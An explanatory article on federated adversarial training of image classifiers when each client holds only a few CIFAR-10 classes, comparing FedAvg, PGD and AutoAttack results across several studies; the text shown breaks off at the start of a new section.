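# Federated adversarial training when each client holds only a few classes

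## What are federated adversarial training and class partitioning?

Federated adversarial training (FAT) trains one machine-learning model to answer correctly even when someone makes small malicious changes to its inputs, using data that stays with many separate owners. It combines two older techniques. In federated learning, each data owner (client) trains a copy of a shared model and a server merges the copies, so no client has to hand over its data. In adversarial training, the model learns from inputs that the trainer has altered to fool it.

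Most FAT experiments use image classification, very often on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 does not come divided among clients, so the experimenter has to divide the training images among them. Class partitioning means dividing the images by class label, so that one client gets, say, only cats and ships. FAT works fairly well when every client holds a random sample of all ten classes, and much worse when each client holds only two classes.

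### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning with phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A phone's photos and typed messages stay on the device, which sends out only model updates. Federated learning also suits institutions such as hospitals that may not pool their patient records. Many FAT experiments are closer to the hospital case, with a handful of clients that all take part in every round. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2026) call this the cross-silo setting in *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, where they train vision transformers (a family of image models) on five clients.

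A round goes like this. The server sends the current global model to the clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data, for one pass or several, and sends back the new parameters. The server averages what it receives, parameter by parameter, and the result is the global model for the next round. The standard averaging rule, FedAvg, weights each client in proportion to its data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_{t+1}^{k}$$

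Here $K$ is the number of clients, $\theta_{t+1}^{k}$ denotes client $k$'s parameters after local training, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total across clients. If five clients have 10,000 images each, each client's weight is 1/5, regardless of what the images show.

Averaging two neural networks doesn't obviously produce a good one, so McMahan and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate samples of 600 digits and averaged their parameters. The average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network when both had started from the same random parameters, but it was bad when they had started from different ones. FedAvg uses the same starting parameters for every client because each round begins from one shared model.

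If each client takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, the weighted average of the resulting models equals one gradient step on the pooled data, so federated training changes nothing. In practice, clients take many steps per round because sending models back and forth is slow compared with computing locally. Their copies move apart during those steps, which researchers call client drift. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in non-adversarial training. Each client's model moves toward the best model for its own data, which can be far from the best model for everyone's data, so the average can be far from it too.

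### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed budget, so that the model misclassifies it. For images, the budget usually limits how far each colour value may move. The common CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, which means that each of an image's 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) may go up or down by at most 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes this small are hard to see.

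Adversarial training builds the attack into the objective. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ with a low average loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the training images $x$ and their labels $y$. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average loss after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

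The $\infty$-norm measures the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

Finding the exact worst change for a deep network is out of practical reach, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In the notation of Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, lightly adapted, one step is

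$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^{(s)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ indicates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value that has exceeded the budget back within it.

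PGD-7, which Aldahdooh and colleagues use for training, takes seven steps of 2/255. If a colour value starts at 100 and the gradient points upwards every time, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108 over the first four steps, and the projection holds it at 108 for the other three. Seven steps could cover 14 levels, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget and turn back if the gradient changes direction on the way.

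Adversarial training increases computing time. Making an attacked image takes seven gradient computations and learning from it takes one more, while an unaltered image takes only one. If a client attacks half of its images, the average is (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 computations per image, which is roughly the factor by which Aldahdooh and colleagues say FAT increases local computation.

FAT uses adversarial training in step two of the federated round and leaves the other steps unchanged. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) writes the adversarial loss over all the data as the weighted sum of the clients' own adversarial losses, with the same weights $n_k/n$ as in FedAvg, so in principle splitting the data loses nothing. In practice, label skew starts to do damage when each client runs PGD against its own drifting copy of the model,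 using only its own images.

### The first recipe, and what it left open

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, published what they believed to be the first study of the combination. In their recipe each client attacks only part of every training batch. For a batch of $N$ images with an attacked share $r$, the client computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{rN} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(\theta, x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i=rN+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(\theta, x_i, y_i\big)$$

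and the server averages the updates as usual. The default share was one half.

Their first tests were deliberately easy, with 51 clients that held equal amounts of data and all took part in every round. On CIFAR-10, with a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255, the federated model classified 70.29% of clean test images and 35.59% of attacked ones correctly. A centrally trained model scored 75.20% and 38.58%, so federated training lowered accuracy by about five points on clean images and three on attacked ones.

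Training was harder on FE-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 users, each treated as a client. With three clients per round, training was unstable and failed to converge, whether clients made half or all of each batch adversarial. It converged only when clients made a tenth of each batch adversarial for the first 200 rounds and eight tenths after that, which gave a robust accuracy of 33.69%, against 37.21% for central training. Zizzo and colleagues also report that models trained on FE-MNIST lost a further 10 to 20% in accuracy when the attacker used 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, and that they could not yet explain a drop of that size.

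Li and colleagues classify FE-MNIST as feature skew, meaning that the same character looks different from one writer to the next. The problem Zizzo and colleagues encountered is therefore related to the class-partition problem but not quite the same.

The 2020 recipe is now mostly a baseline. Chen and colleagues named it MixFAT and compared it with their own method, which trains only on attacked images. Aldahdooh and colleagues still use one part of it in 2026, attacking half of each batch.

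Zizzo and colleagues also studied malicious clients, which are a separate problem from the one above, though both involve attacks. In an evasion attack, someone sends an altered input, such as a doctored photograph, to a finished model, without needing to take part in its training. In a poisoning attack, a client sends corrupted updates to the server during training. FAT is designed to defend against evasion attacks. In the class-partition experiments, every client is honest, and any harm a client does comes from holding only a few classes.

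### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Experimenters test a FAT model twice on the same images. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. CIFAR-10 experiments normally test the global model on all ten classes, even when each client has seen only a few.

A robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack and the budget. PGD may miss a harmful change, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, and a better attack can lower that limit. The usual choice is AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two improved versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake;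 and Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use the model's gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. This rule accounts for much of AutoAttack's strength, because two attacks can fool a model on different images even when they leave it with the same robust accuracy. For example, if a model correctly classifies 30% of images under each of two attacks but only 20% under both, its combined score is 20%.

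In the label-skewed CIFAR-10 experiments of Chen and colleagues, MixFAT had a clean accuracy of 53.35% and a robust accuracy of 26.27% under 20-step PGD and 21.89% under AutoAttack. That four-point gap is bigger than many of the improvements reported for new methods in this field, so a PGD score from one paper shouldn't be ranked against an AutoAttack score from another.

### Ways to split ten classes among five clients

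A partition is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's data is a random sample of the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with five clients, each gets about 1,000 images of every class. McMahan and colleagues define an IID partition as one where a client's local loss, averaged over the random draw of its data, equals the global loss. When the partition is not IID, a client's local loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the global loss.

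Label skew is one way of not being IID. Chen and colleagues define it by two conditions. The clients have different proportions of the classes, and, given a class, its examples come from the same distribution everywhere. A client may have no cats, but if it has cats they look like everyone else's cats. (Not everyone writes the definition this way. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) instead holds fixed the probability of a label given an image. Where classes overlap in appearance that is a different assumption, since a blurry animal is more likely to be a cat on a client that has no dogs.)

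The crudest form of label skew is the k-class partition, in which each client holds only k classes. It goes back to the 2016 paper on federated learning, in which McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients held only two digits. They called the split pathological and intended it as a stress test. Ordinary training still worked, but more slowly. In one configuration, the model needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 on an IID split.

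With five clients and ten classes, a smaller number of classes per client (k) makes the split harsher because clients have fewer classes in common. If each client holds two classes, there are 5 × 2 = 10 slots, so to cover all ten classes, each must sit on exactly one client, and no two clients share a class. If each client holds four classes, there are 20 slots, so a class sits on two clients on average. A simple way to build either split is to sort the images by class, cut them into 5 × k equal sets and give each client k of them. The 4-class column below shows one of many possible arrangements.

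| Client | IID | 4-class | 2-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 images of every class | 2,500 each of classes 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5,000 each of classes 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 images of every class | 2,500 each of classes 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5,000 each of classes 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 images of every class | 2,500 each of classes 8, 9, 0, 1 | 5,000 each of classes 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1,000 images of every class | 2,500 each of classes 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5,000 each of classes 6, 7 |
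| 5 | 1,000 images of every class | 2,500 each of classes 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5,000 each of classes 8, 9 |

Every client has 10,000 images in all three columns, so FedAvg gives each one a weight of 1/5. Only the mix of classes changes. Aldahdooh and colleagues use these three kinds of partition and also give their five clients equal amounts of data. If they distribute the whole training set, their 2-class split has to be disjoint, because a client with 10,000 images from two classes of 5,000 must hold every image in both classes.

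Other papers can split the data differently, so "two classes per client" doesn't fully describe an experiment. Li and colleagues draw k classes at random for each client and then divide every class equally among the clients that drew it. They use ten clients by default. With five clients and k = 2, a literal version of that draw would assign a given class to no client about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the model would never train on it.

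The Dirichlet partition is softer. For each class separately, the experimenter draws five random shares that add up to one, and divides the class among the clients accordingly. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter β sets how uneven they tend to be. With five clients, a client's share of a class averages 20%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16/(5\beta+1)}$. That is about 6 percentage points at β = 10, 21 points at β = 0.5 and 33 points at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero the standard deviation approaches 40 points, the value for a class that goes whole to a single client. Here is an invented example of the kind of split that a β around 0.5 can produce, in images per class:

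| Client | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | 100 | 0 | 1,200 | 400 | 2,600 | 300 | 900 | 3,100 | 1,800 | 13,500 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,400 | 800 | 500 | 0 | 1,400 | 4,100 | 0 | 600 | 300 | 10,300 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,900 | 300 | 2,800 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 1,700 | 200 | 2,500 | 10,400 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 0 | 3,500 | 100 | 700 | 200 | 500 | 2,200 | 1,100 | 0 | 9,800 |
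| 5 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 400 | 3,000 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 6,000 |

Most clients here have a few plentiful classes, several scarce ones and one or two that are missing. They also have different amounts of data, so FedAvg would give client 1 a weight of 0.27 and client 5 a weight of 0.12. In a k-class split with equal-sized sets, each client has either many examples of a class or none.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, lists Dirichlet partitioning among the most widely used ways to simulate non-IID data, and class-based partitioning as another common one. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) attributes the growing number of protocols to a lack of consensus about which scenarios a method should pass. Two FAT papers can therefore both report results "on non-IID CIFAR-10" even though they split the data in quite different ways.

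### The score of a model that ignores its input

A useful baseline for low robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 is 10%, the score of a model that gives every image the same label. The test set has 1,000 images of each of ten classes, so a model that always answers "cat" gets only the 1,000 cats right, for a clean accuracy of 10%. Its robust accuracy is also 10% under PGD, AutoAttack or any other attack, because no change to the image changes the answer. A robust accuracy of 12% is therefore two points better than that of a model that has learned nothing, and 8% is worse, even if the clean accuracy is high. Under the 2-class partition, Aldahdooh and colleagues report robust accuracies both above and below 10%.

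Similarly, a model that predicts only one client's classes can reach at most 20% clean accuracy on the ten-class test if each client holds two classes, and at most 40% if each holds four. A global model that exceeds the limit for its setting has learned something from more than one client.

When a test set isn't balanced, a model can score higher by always guessing the most common class. In SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, the digit 1 makes up nearly a fifth of the test images. Chen and colleagues report that MixFAT scored 19.57% on clean SVHN images and 19.75% under 20-step PGD. Both scores are close to the share of 1s, which suggests that the model answered "1" to almost everything rather than that it resisted the attack. AutoAttack still lowered the score to 14.80%, so at least some of the model's answers must have depended on the image.

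## How much robustness is lost when each client holds only a few classes?

FAT with plain FedAvg lost about a sixth of its robust accuracy when each client held four of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and about seven tenths when each held two. These figures come from the most complete measurements so far, in which Aldahdooh and colleagues trained the same twelve vision transformers with five clients on IID, 4-class and 2-class partitions, changing only the mix of classes.

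### Twelve transformers on three partitions

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and compares the tokens over many layers. The twelve models are four networks with three classification heads each. ViT-S and ViT-B are a small and a large version of the standard design, with about 22 and 86.5 million parameters. T2T-14 merges neighbouring tokens in stages, and TNT-S runs a smaller transformer inside each patch. The CLS head uses a single extra token that summarises the image, the VIS head uses the patch tokens, and the combined head uses both.

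Every model started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and trained for 50 rounds with one pass over the local data per round. The test attack was PGD-7 at 8/255, the same attack the clients trained on. The table shows the mean over the twelve models in per cent, calculated from the individual results.

| FedAvg, mean of 12 models | IID | 4-class | 2-class |
|---|---|---|---|
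| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 98.0 | 97.1 | 85.1 |
| Clean accuracy, FAT | 89.7 | 85.7 | 71.2 |
| Robust accuracy, FAT | 27.5 | 22.8 | 8.0 |

Robust accuracy falls by 4.7 points when the number of classes per client drops from ten to four, and by another 14.8 points when it drops from four to two. Clients still share classes when each holds four, but probably not when each holds two.

The 2-class average of 8.0% is below the 10% a model would score by giving every image the same label. Five of the twelve models beat 10%, and the best scored 13.36%. Aldahdooh and colleagues report the best robust accuracy of each run rather than the last, so the other seven didn't reach 10% at any point in training.

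These models' clean accuracies under the 2-class partition still range from 50% to 88%, while a model that could recognize only one client's classes would get at most 20%. So FedAvg does combine what the clients learn about unaltered images, but it mostly fails to combine their resistance to attack.

### Ordinary and adversarial training side by side

ViT-S with the CLS head is a fairly typical case.

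| ViT-S, CLS head, FedAvg | IID | 4-class | 2-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 97.35% | 96.05% | 83.52% |
| Clean accuracy, FAT | 82.73% | 75.18% | 58.51% |
| Robust accuracy, FAT | 35.57% | 29.62% | 10.83% |

Compared with IID data, giving each client four classes lowers the accuracy of ordinary training by 1.3 points and the robust accuracy of FAT by about 6 points. With two classes per client, the losses are about 14 and 25 points. The difference is larger in relative terms, as the ordinary model keeps 86% of its IID accuracy and the FAT model keeps 30% of its IID robust accuracy.

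Some of that robust loss is just clean loss, because an image that the model gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly separates the two, assuming that the attack never corrects a wrong answer. On the IID partition, about 43% of the images that ViT-S classifies correctly survive the attack. The share falls to 39% with four classes per client and to 19% with two, which is less than half the IID share.

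The same pattern is stronger with ViT-B. Averaged over its three heads, clean accuracy under ordinary training falls only from 98.7% to 96.5% with the 2-class partition. Under FAT, robust accuracy falls from 26.9% to 6.0% while clean accuracy is still 85%, so someone who tested only on unaltered images would miss the loss of robustness.

With the VIS head, TNT-S's clean accuracy in ordinary training drops from 97.82% to 64.11%, a loss of about 34 points, while its robust accuracy under FAT drops by about 24 points. The loss in ordinary training is larger in points for three of the twelve models, but robust accuracy falls further as a proportion of the IID score in all twelve. Aldahdooh and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.03 for ordinary training and 0.1 for FAT, so the attack isn't the only difference between the two.

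### The model that got better with fewer classes

T2T-14 is an exception. Its robust accuracy is higher on the 4-class partition than on the IID partition with all three heads, rising from 11.07% to 16.89% with the CLS head, from 9.00% to 9.12% with the VIS head, and from 14.52% to 15.65% with the combined head. The averages by network below are again calculated from the individual results.

| Robust accuracy, mean of 3 heads | IID | 4-class | 2-class |
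|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 35.4% | 30.2% | 11.5% |
| ViT-B | 26.9% | 16.1% | 6.0% |
| T2T-14 | 11.5% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| TNT-S | 36.0% | 31.0% | 10.8% |

T2T-14 had hardly any robustness to lose, so the rise in its robustness under label skew doesn't show that skew helps it. On the IID partition, its FAT models average 97.6% accuracy on clean images, about half a point below its ordinary models, and are close to the 10% baseline under attack, which suggests that adversarial training had barely changed them. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the weak robustness to the way PGD's changes to T2T images concentrate in some spatial frequencies. That may explain why robustness is low, but not why it rises under skew.

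Chance could explain at least part of these rises. Each result is a single number with no spread over repeated runs, and taking the best round of a run favours runs whose results fluctuate more between rounds. The 0.12-point rise with the VIS head is too small to mean anything. The rise of almost six points with the CLS head is harder to dismiss, but without repeated runs there's no way to tell whether it is due to chance.

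T2T-14 does affect the overall average, though. The other nine models average 32.8%, 25.8% and 9.4%, so without T2T-14 the 4-class partition lowers average robustness by 7 points instead of 4.7. All nine lose robustness at that step, with drops ranging from 3.3 points (TNT-S with the VIS head) to 13.6 points (ViT-B with the CLS head).

Fifty rounds may be enough for a pretrained transformer on an IID partition but too few on a 2-class one, in which case some of the measured loss of robustness comes from unfinished training. The aggregation rule also matters, but FedProx and SCAFFOLD, which are meant to reduce client drift, mostly did worse here than FedAvg.

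### From 5 to 1,000 classes per client

CIFAR-10 has too few classes to show in much detail how robustness changes as each client holds more of them. In *FedAPT*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each client 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or all 1,000 of ImageNet's classes. Robust accuracy rose as clients got more classes.

Their set-up is very different from training a network on CIFAR-10. They start from CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions, which classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The clients keep CLIP's weights fixed and train only prompts, short strings of extra vectors added alongside the words or the image patches. Each class has eight training images. Training uses a 3-step PGD attack and testing uses a 100-step one, both at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

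FedAPT is also the name of the method that Zhai and colleagues propose. It tries to tell each client something about the classes it doesn't have. Clients send the server embeddings (numerical representations) of their text inputs, which include their class names, and the server keeps a running average that they call the beacon:

$$B_t = 0.9\,B_{t-1} + 0.1\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_t^k$$

Here $W_t^k$ is the embeddings from client $k$ in round $t$, and $K$ is the number of clients. Each client has a small network called the prompt generator, which combines the beacon with the text prompts to produce prompts for the image side. The client makes its adversarial examples with those prompts in place, and the server averages the updated prompts and generators with equal weights.

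With 10 classes per client, FedAPT reached 28.36% robust accuracy on ImageNet, while the best of five other prompt-tuning methods, all merged with FedAvg, reached 19.60%. With 20 classes per client, FedAPT reached 31.03%. Zhai and colleagues report a lead of 6.89 points there, which would put the best alternative at about 24%. Doubling the number of classes per client therefore raised FedAPT's accuracy by nearly 3 points and the best alternative's by about 4.5. All of these scores are well above the 0.1% that always giving the same answer would score on a balanced test with 1,000 classes.

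FedAPT's lead over the best alternative changes along the sweep:

| Classes per client | Number of clients | FedAPT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.75 |
| 20 | 50 | 6.89 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1 | none, or slightly behind |

The middle column follows from the number of classes per client, because no two clients share a class. With 1,000 classes, 5 per client makes 200 clients with 40 images each, and 1,000 per client makes a single client with all 8,000 images. The main problem with reading the sweep as a measurement of class skew is that as the classes per client go up, the number of clients goes down and each client gets more data. Either change could improve the model even if class skew had no effect. The CIFAR-10 experiment with five clients doesn't have this problem, but it covers only three points on the curve.

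The shrinking lead fits the idea that FedAPT makes up for missing classes, because the lead disappears when no classes are missing. But the beacon doesn't account for much of the lead. When Zhai and colleagues removed the beacon, average robust accuracy over eleven datasets fell by 1.83 points, whereas FedAPT's lead on those datasets was between 4.6 and 11.5 points, depending on the number of images per class. Most of the gain probably comes from the prompt generator, which FedAPT would have even without information about other clients' classes.

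### Earlier comparisons with centralised training

Before the transformer experiments, two studies had compared FAT with adversarial training on pooled data. In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues found that with 51 clients, robust accuracy on MNIST fell by about two points, from 92.76% to 90.92%, close to the three-point loss on CIFAR-10. The loss was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, where robust accuracy fell from 80.35% to 69.41% while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. So splitting the data can reduce robust accuracy even under conditions that they called idealised.

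Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, measured the loss from splitting the data separately from the loss from skewing it. They trained two small convolutional networks, Network-in-Network (NIN) and VGG-9, on CIFAR-10 and a third on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Each of the five clients made one pass over its data per round. The attack was 10-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and a much larger 0.3 for EMNIST.

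| Model and measure | Centralised | IID | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIN, clean, ordinary training | 88% | 87% | 78.5% |
| NIN, clean, FAT | 75% | 74.5% | 67% |
| NIN, robust, FAT | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| VGG-9, clean, ordinary training | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| VGG-9, clean, FAT | 75% | 75% | 68.5% |
| VGG-9, robust, FAT | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| EMNIST network, clean, ordinary training | 87% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
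| EMNIST network, clean, FAT | 84.5% | 84% | 84% |
| EMNIST network, robust, FAT | 72% | 72% | 58% |

(In the "Centralised" column, FAT means ordinary adversarial training on the pooled data.)

With five clients, federated training reduced robust accuracy only when the partition was skewed, not when it was IID. Shah and colleagues conclude that skew causes a much larger drop under adversarial training than under ordinary training, and their VGG-9 and EMNIST results support this. Their NIN results don't, at least when the drop is measured in percentage points. Ordinary training lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy, while federated adversarial training lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy and 6 points of robust accuracy.

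The losses here are also much smaller than the transformers' losses under the 2-class partition, probably partly because Shah and colleagues gave every client some images of every class. On CIFAR-10 with five clients, each client had 92% of the images of two classes (4,600 per class) and 2% of the images of each of the other eight (100 per class). Those 800 images from the other classes made up 8% of a client's data. The two studies also differ in their networks, starting weights and length of training, so we can't tell how much of the difference in losses those images explain.

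Shah and colleagues also varied the number of clients, which in their scheme changes the number of main classes per client. VGG-9 reached 39% robust accuracy with two clients, each with five main classes, and 35.7% with five clients. With ten clients and one main class each, it was at 33.9% and had not converged when training stopped after 900 rounds. NIN's robust accuracy fell from 39.5% to 36% to 31.2% across the same settings. The later work found the same trend, though having more clients again means that each has less data.

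FAT also converges slowly on skewed data. On the five-client skewed partition, NIN needed about 800 rounds under FAT and 300 under ordinary training. These networks started from random weights, so the numbers don't carry over to pretrained transformers, but they are one reason to wonder whether 50 rounds is enough.

### One class per client

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023) studied the extreme case of one class per client in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*. They trained a modified ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients for 100 rounds. They tested it with several attacks, including PGD, the single-step FGSM, and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it.

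| Partition, 10 clients | Clean | FGSM | C&W | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 66.23% | 51.51% | 76% | 77% |
| Two classes | 57.82% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| One class | 10.97% | 1.61% | 11% | 11% |
| Two classes, plus shared images | 85.04% | 63.97% | 72% | 67% |
| One class, plus shared images | 67.42% | 41.18% | 53% | 48% |

Dang and colleagues report that robustness falls by 25% under C&W and 23.4% under PGD when clients hold two classes each instead of IID data. These losses are relative to the IID scores, and equal 19 and 18 percentage points respectively.

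These robust accuracies have a serious problem. On the IID partition, the model scores 77% under PGD and 66.23% with no attack, and a working attack can't make a model eleven points more accurate. The likely cause is the Gaussian noise that Dang and colleagues add to the test images, which they expect to disturb the attacker's calculated changes. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and if colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 levels out of 255, three times the attack's budget. An attacker who knew about the noise could allow for it, so the table doesn't measure robustness in the same sense as the other experiments here.

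The one-class clean accuracy is easier to believe. At 10.97%, after 100 rounds, the global model was almost no better than one that always gives the same answer. (This run also used one local pass per round, where the IID and two-class runs used three.)

In the bottom two rows, the clients also trained on some common data. Dang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images per class and gave the clients 500 of each, a balanced set of 5,000 images. In the one-class case, this raised clean accuracy from 10.97% to 67.42%. That is a large gain from a tenth of the training set, and it is consistent with the small losses found by Shah and colleagues, whose clients were never without a class. However, sharing data requires someone to hand over images, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

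### How far this is from the best centralised models

*RobustBench*, the standard public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack to score them. Its CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 budget has 98 models, the newest from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Initial Query*, a data-extraction exercise on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces an older copy of the list, where the top model had 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that a larger network, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, has since taken first place, so the record is now above 71%. With FedAvg, the best of the twelve federated transformers reached 36.93% robust accuracy on the IID partition, under PGD-7, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

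Very little of that gap is necessarily due to federated learning. The 71.07% model is a very large network built for this task, and it trained on 50 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10, a thousand times as many images as the five clients had between them. A fairer comparison is with PreactResNet-18, a small network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that it reaches 46.95% under AutoAttack after central training with 10-step PGD. That is still ten points above the best FedAvg result, even though AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used to test FedAvg.

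The training recipes also differ too much to attribute those ten points to federation. The transformers were trained with attacks on only half of each batch. Their training images were also enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, and if the attack acts on the enlarged images, as the description of the training suggests, it can change 49 times as many colour values. Aldahdooh and colleagues didn't train any of their models centrally, so there is no centralized result for comparison.

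## Why do missing classes harm adversarial training more than ordinary training?

Chen and colleagues prove that different class frequencies make client models diverge, but their proof doesn't involve the attack, so it applies equally to ordinary training. The explanations for the extra damage under FAT are weaker. They consist of a short calculation about gradients, some measurements of how far client models move, and a conjecture that local attacks make biased models more biased. It's also unclear how general the extra damage is, because skew lowered clean accuracy about as much as robust accuracy in several experiments with convolutional networks.

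### Clients with different classes learn different probabilities

Training pushes a classifier's outputs towards the probability of each class given the image. On client $i$, Bayes' rule gives that probability as

$$p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p_i(y)}{\sum_{l} p(x \mid l)\,p_i(l)}$$

Under label skew, $p(x \mid y)$, which is how common image $x$ is among images of class $y$, is the same on every client. The share of class $y$ in client $i$'s data, $p_i(y)$, differs between clients, so two clients that both learn perfectly from their own data should still give different answers to the same image.

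Suppose 90% of client A's pictures are of cats and 10% are of dogs, client B's proportions are the reverse, and blurry pictures are four times as common among cat pictures as among dog pictures. The odds that a blurry picture shows a cat are then 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 (97%) for client A and 4 to 9 (31%) for client B. Both answers are correct for the client's own data, as is 0% for a third client that has no cats, whatever the picture looks like.

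Chen and colleagues state this generally as Lemma 1. If labels are skewed and every class can produce the same set of images, then for any two clients $i$ and $u$ there is some image and class with $p_i(y \mid x) \neq p_u(y \mid x)$. When both clients hold the same classes in different proportions, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the two probabilities were always equal. Writing both sides with Bayes' rule and cancelling $p(x \mid y)$ leaves

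$$\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(y)} = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(y)}$$

Summing over all images makes both numerators equal 1, so $p_i(y) = p_u(y)$ for every class, which contradicts the skew. If one client lacks a class that the other has, the proof is immediate, because the first client's probability for that class is zero for every image and the other's is positive for some images.

The condition about images is stricter than it sounds, because it requires every picture that could be a cat to have some chance, however small, of being a ship. If the condition fails, a client with no cat images may have no data resembling a given cat photograph, so its data doesn't determine the right answer for that photograph.

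Proposition 1 moves from probabilities to parameters. Chen and colleagues measure how far apart $m$ local models are by their sample variance:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big\|\theta_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j\Big\|^2$$

Suppose that some parameter setting $\theta_i^*$ reproduces client $i$'s class probabilities exactly. These probabilities differ between clients, so the settings do too, and their variance $(s^*)^2$ is above zero. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The variance of the trained parameters across clients, $s^2$, therefore converges to $(s^*)^2$ with probability one, and giving each client more data of the same kind doesn't bring the models together.

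Deep networks don't fit these assumptions well. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so there is no single true parameter setting. FedAvg clients also stop training after one or a few passes over their data, long before reaching a local optimum. The proposition doesn't give the size of $(s^*)^2$, so it's better read as an argument about the direction of the effect than as an estimate of its size.

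Class frequencies could matter more under attack, although this is an inference from Bayes' rule and not a claim that Chen and colleagues make. Frequencies have little influence when the evidence in the image is strong. If a sharp picture is 1,000 times as common among cats as among dogs, client A's model assigns "cat" a probability of 99.99% and client B's assigns it 99.1%, so both classify the picture as a cat. If an attack weakens the evidence to four to one, as in the blurry picture, the two models disagree.

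### How a client unlearns a class it doesn't have

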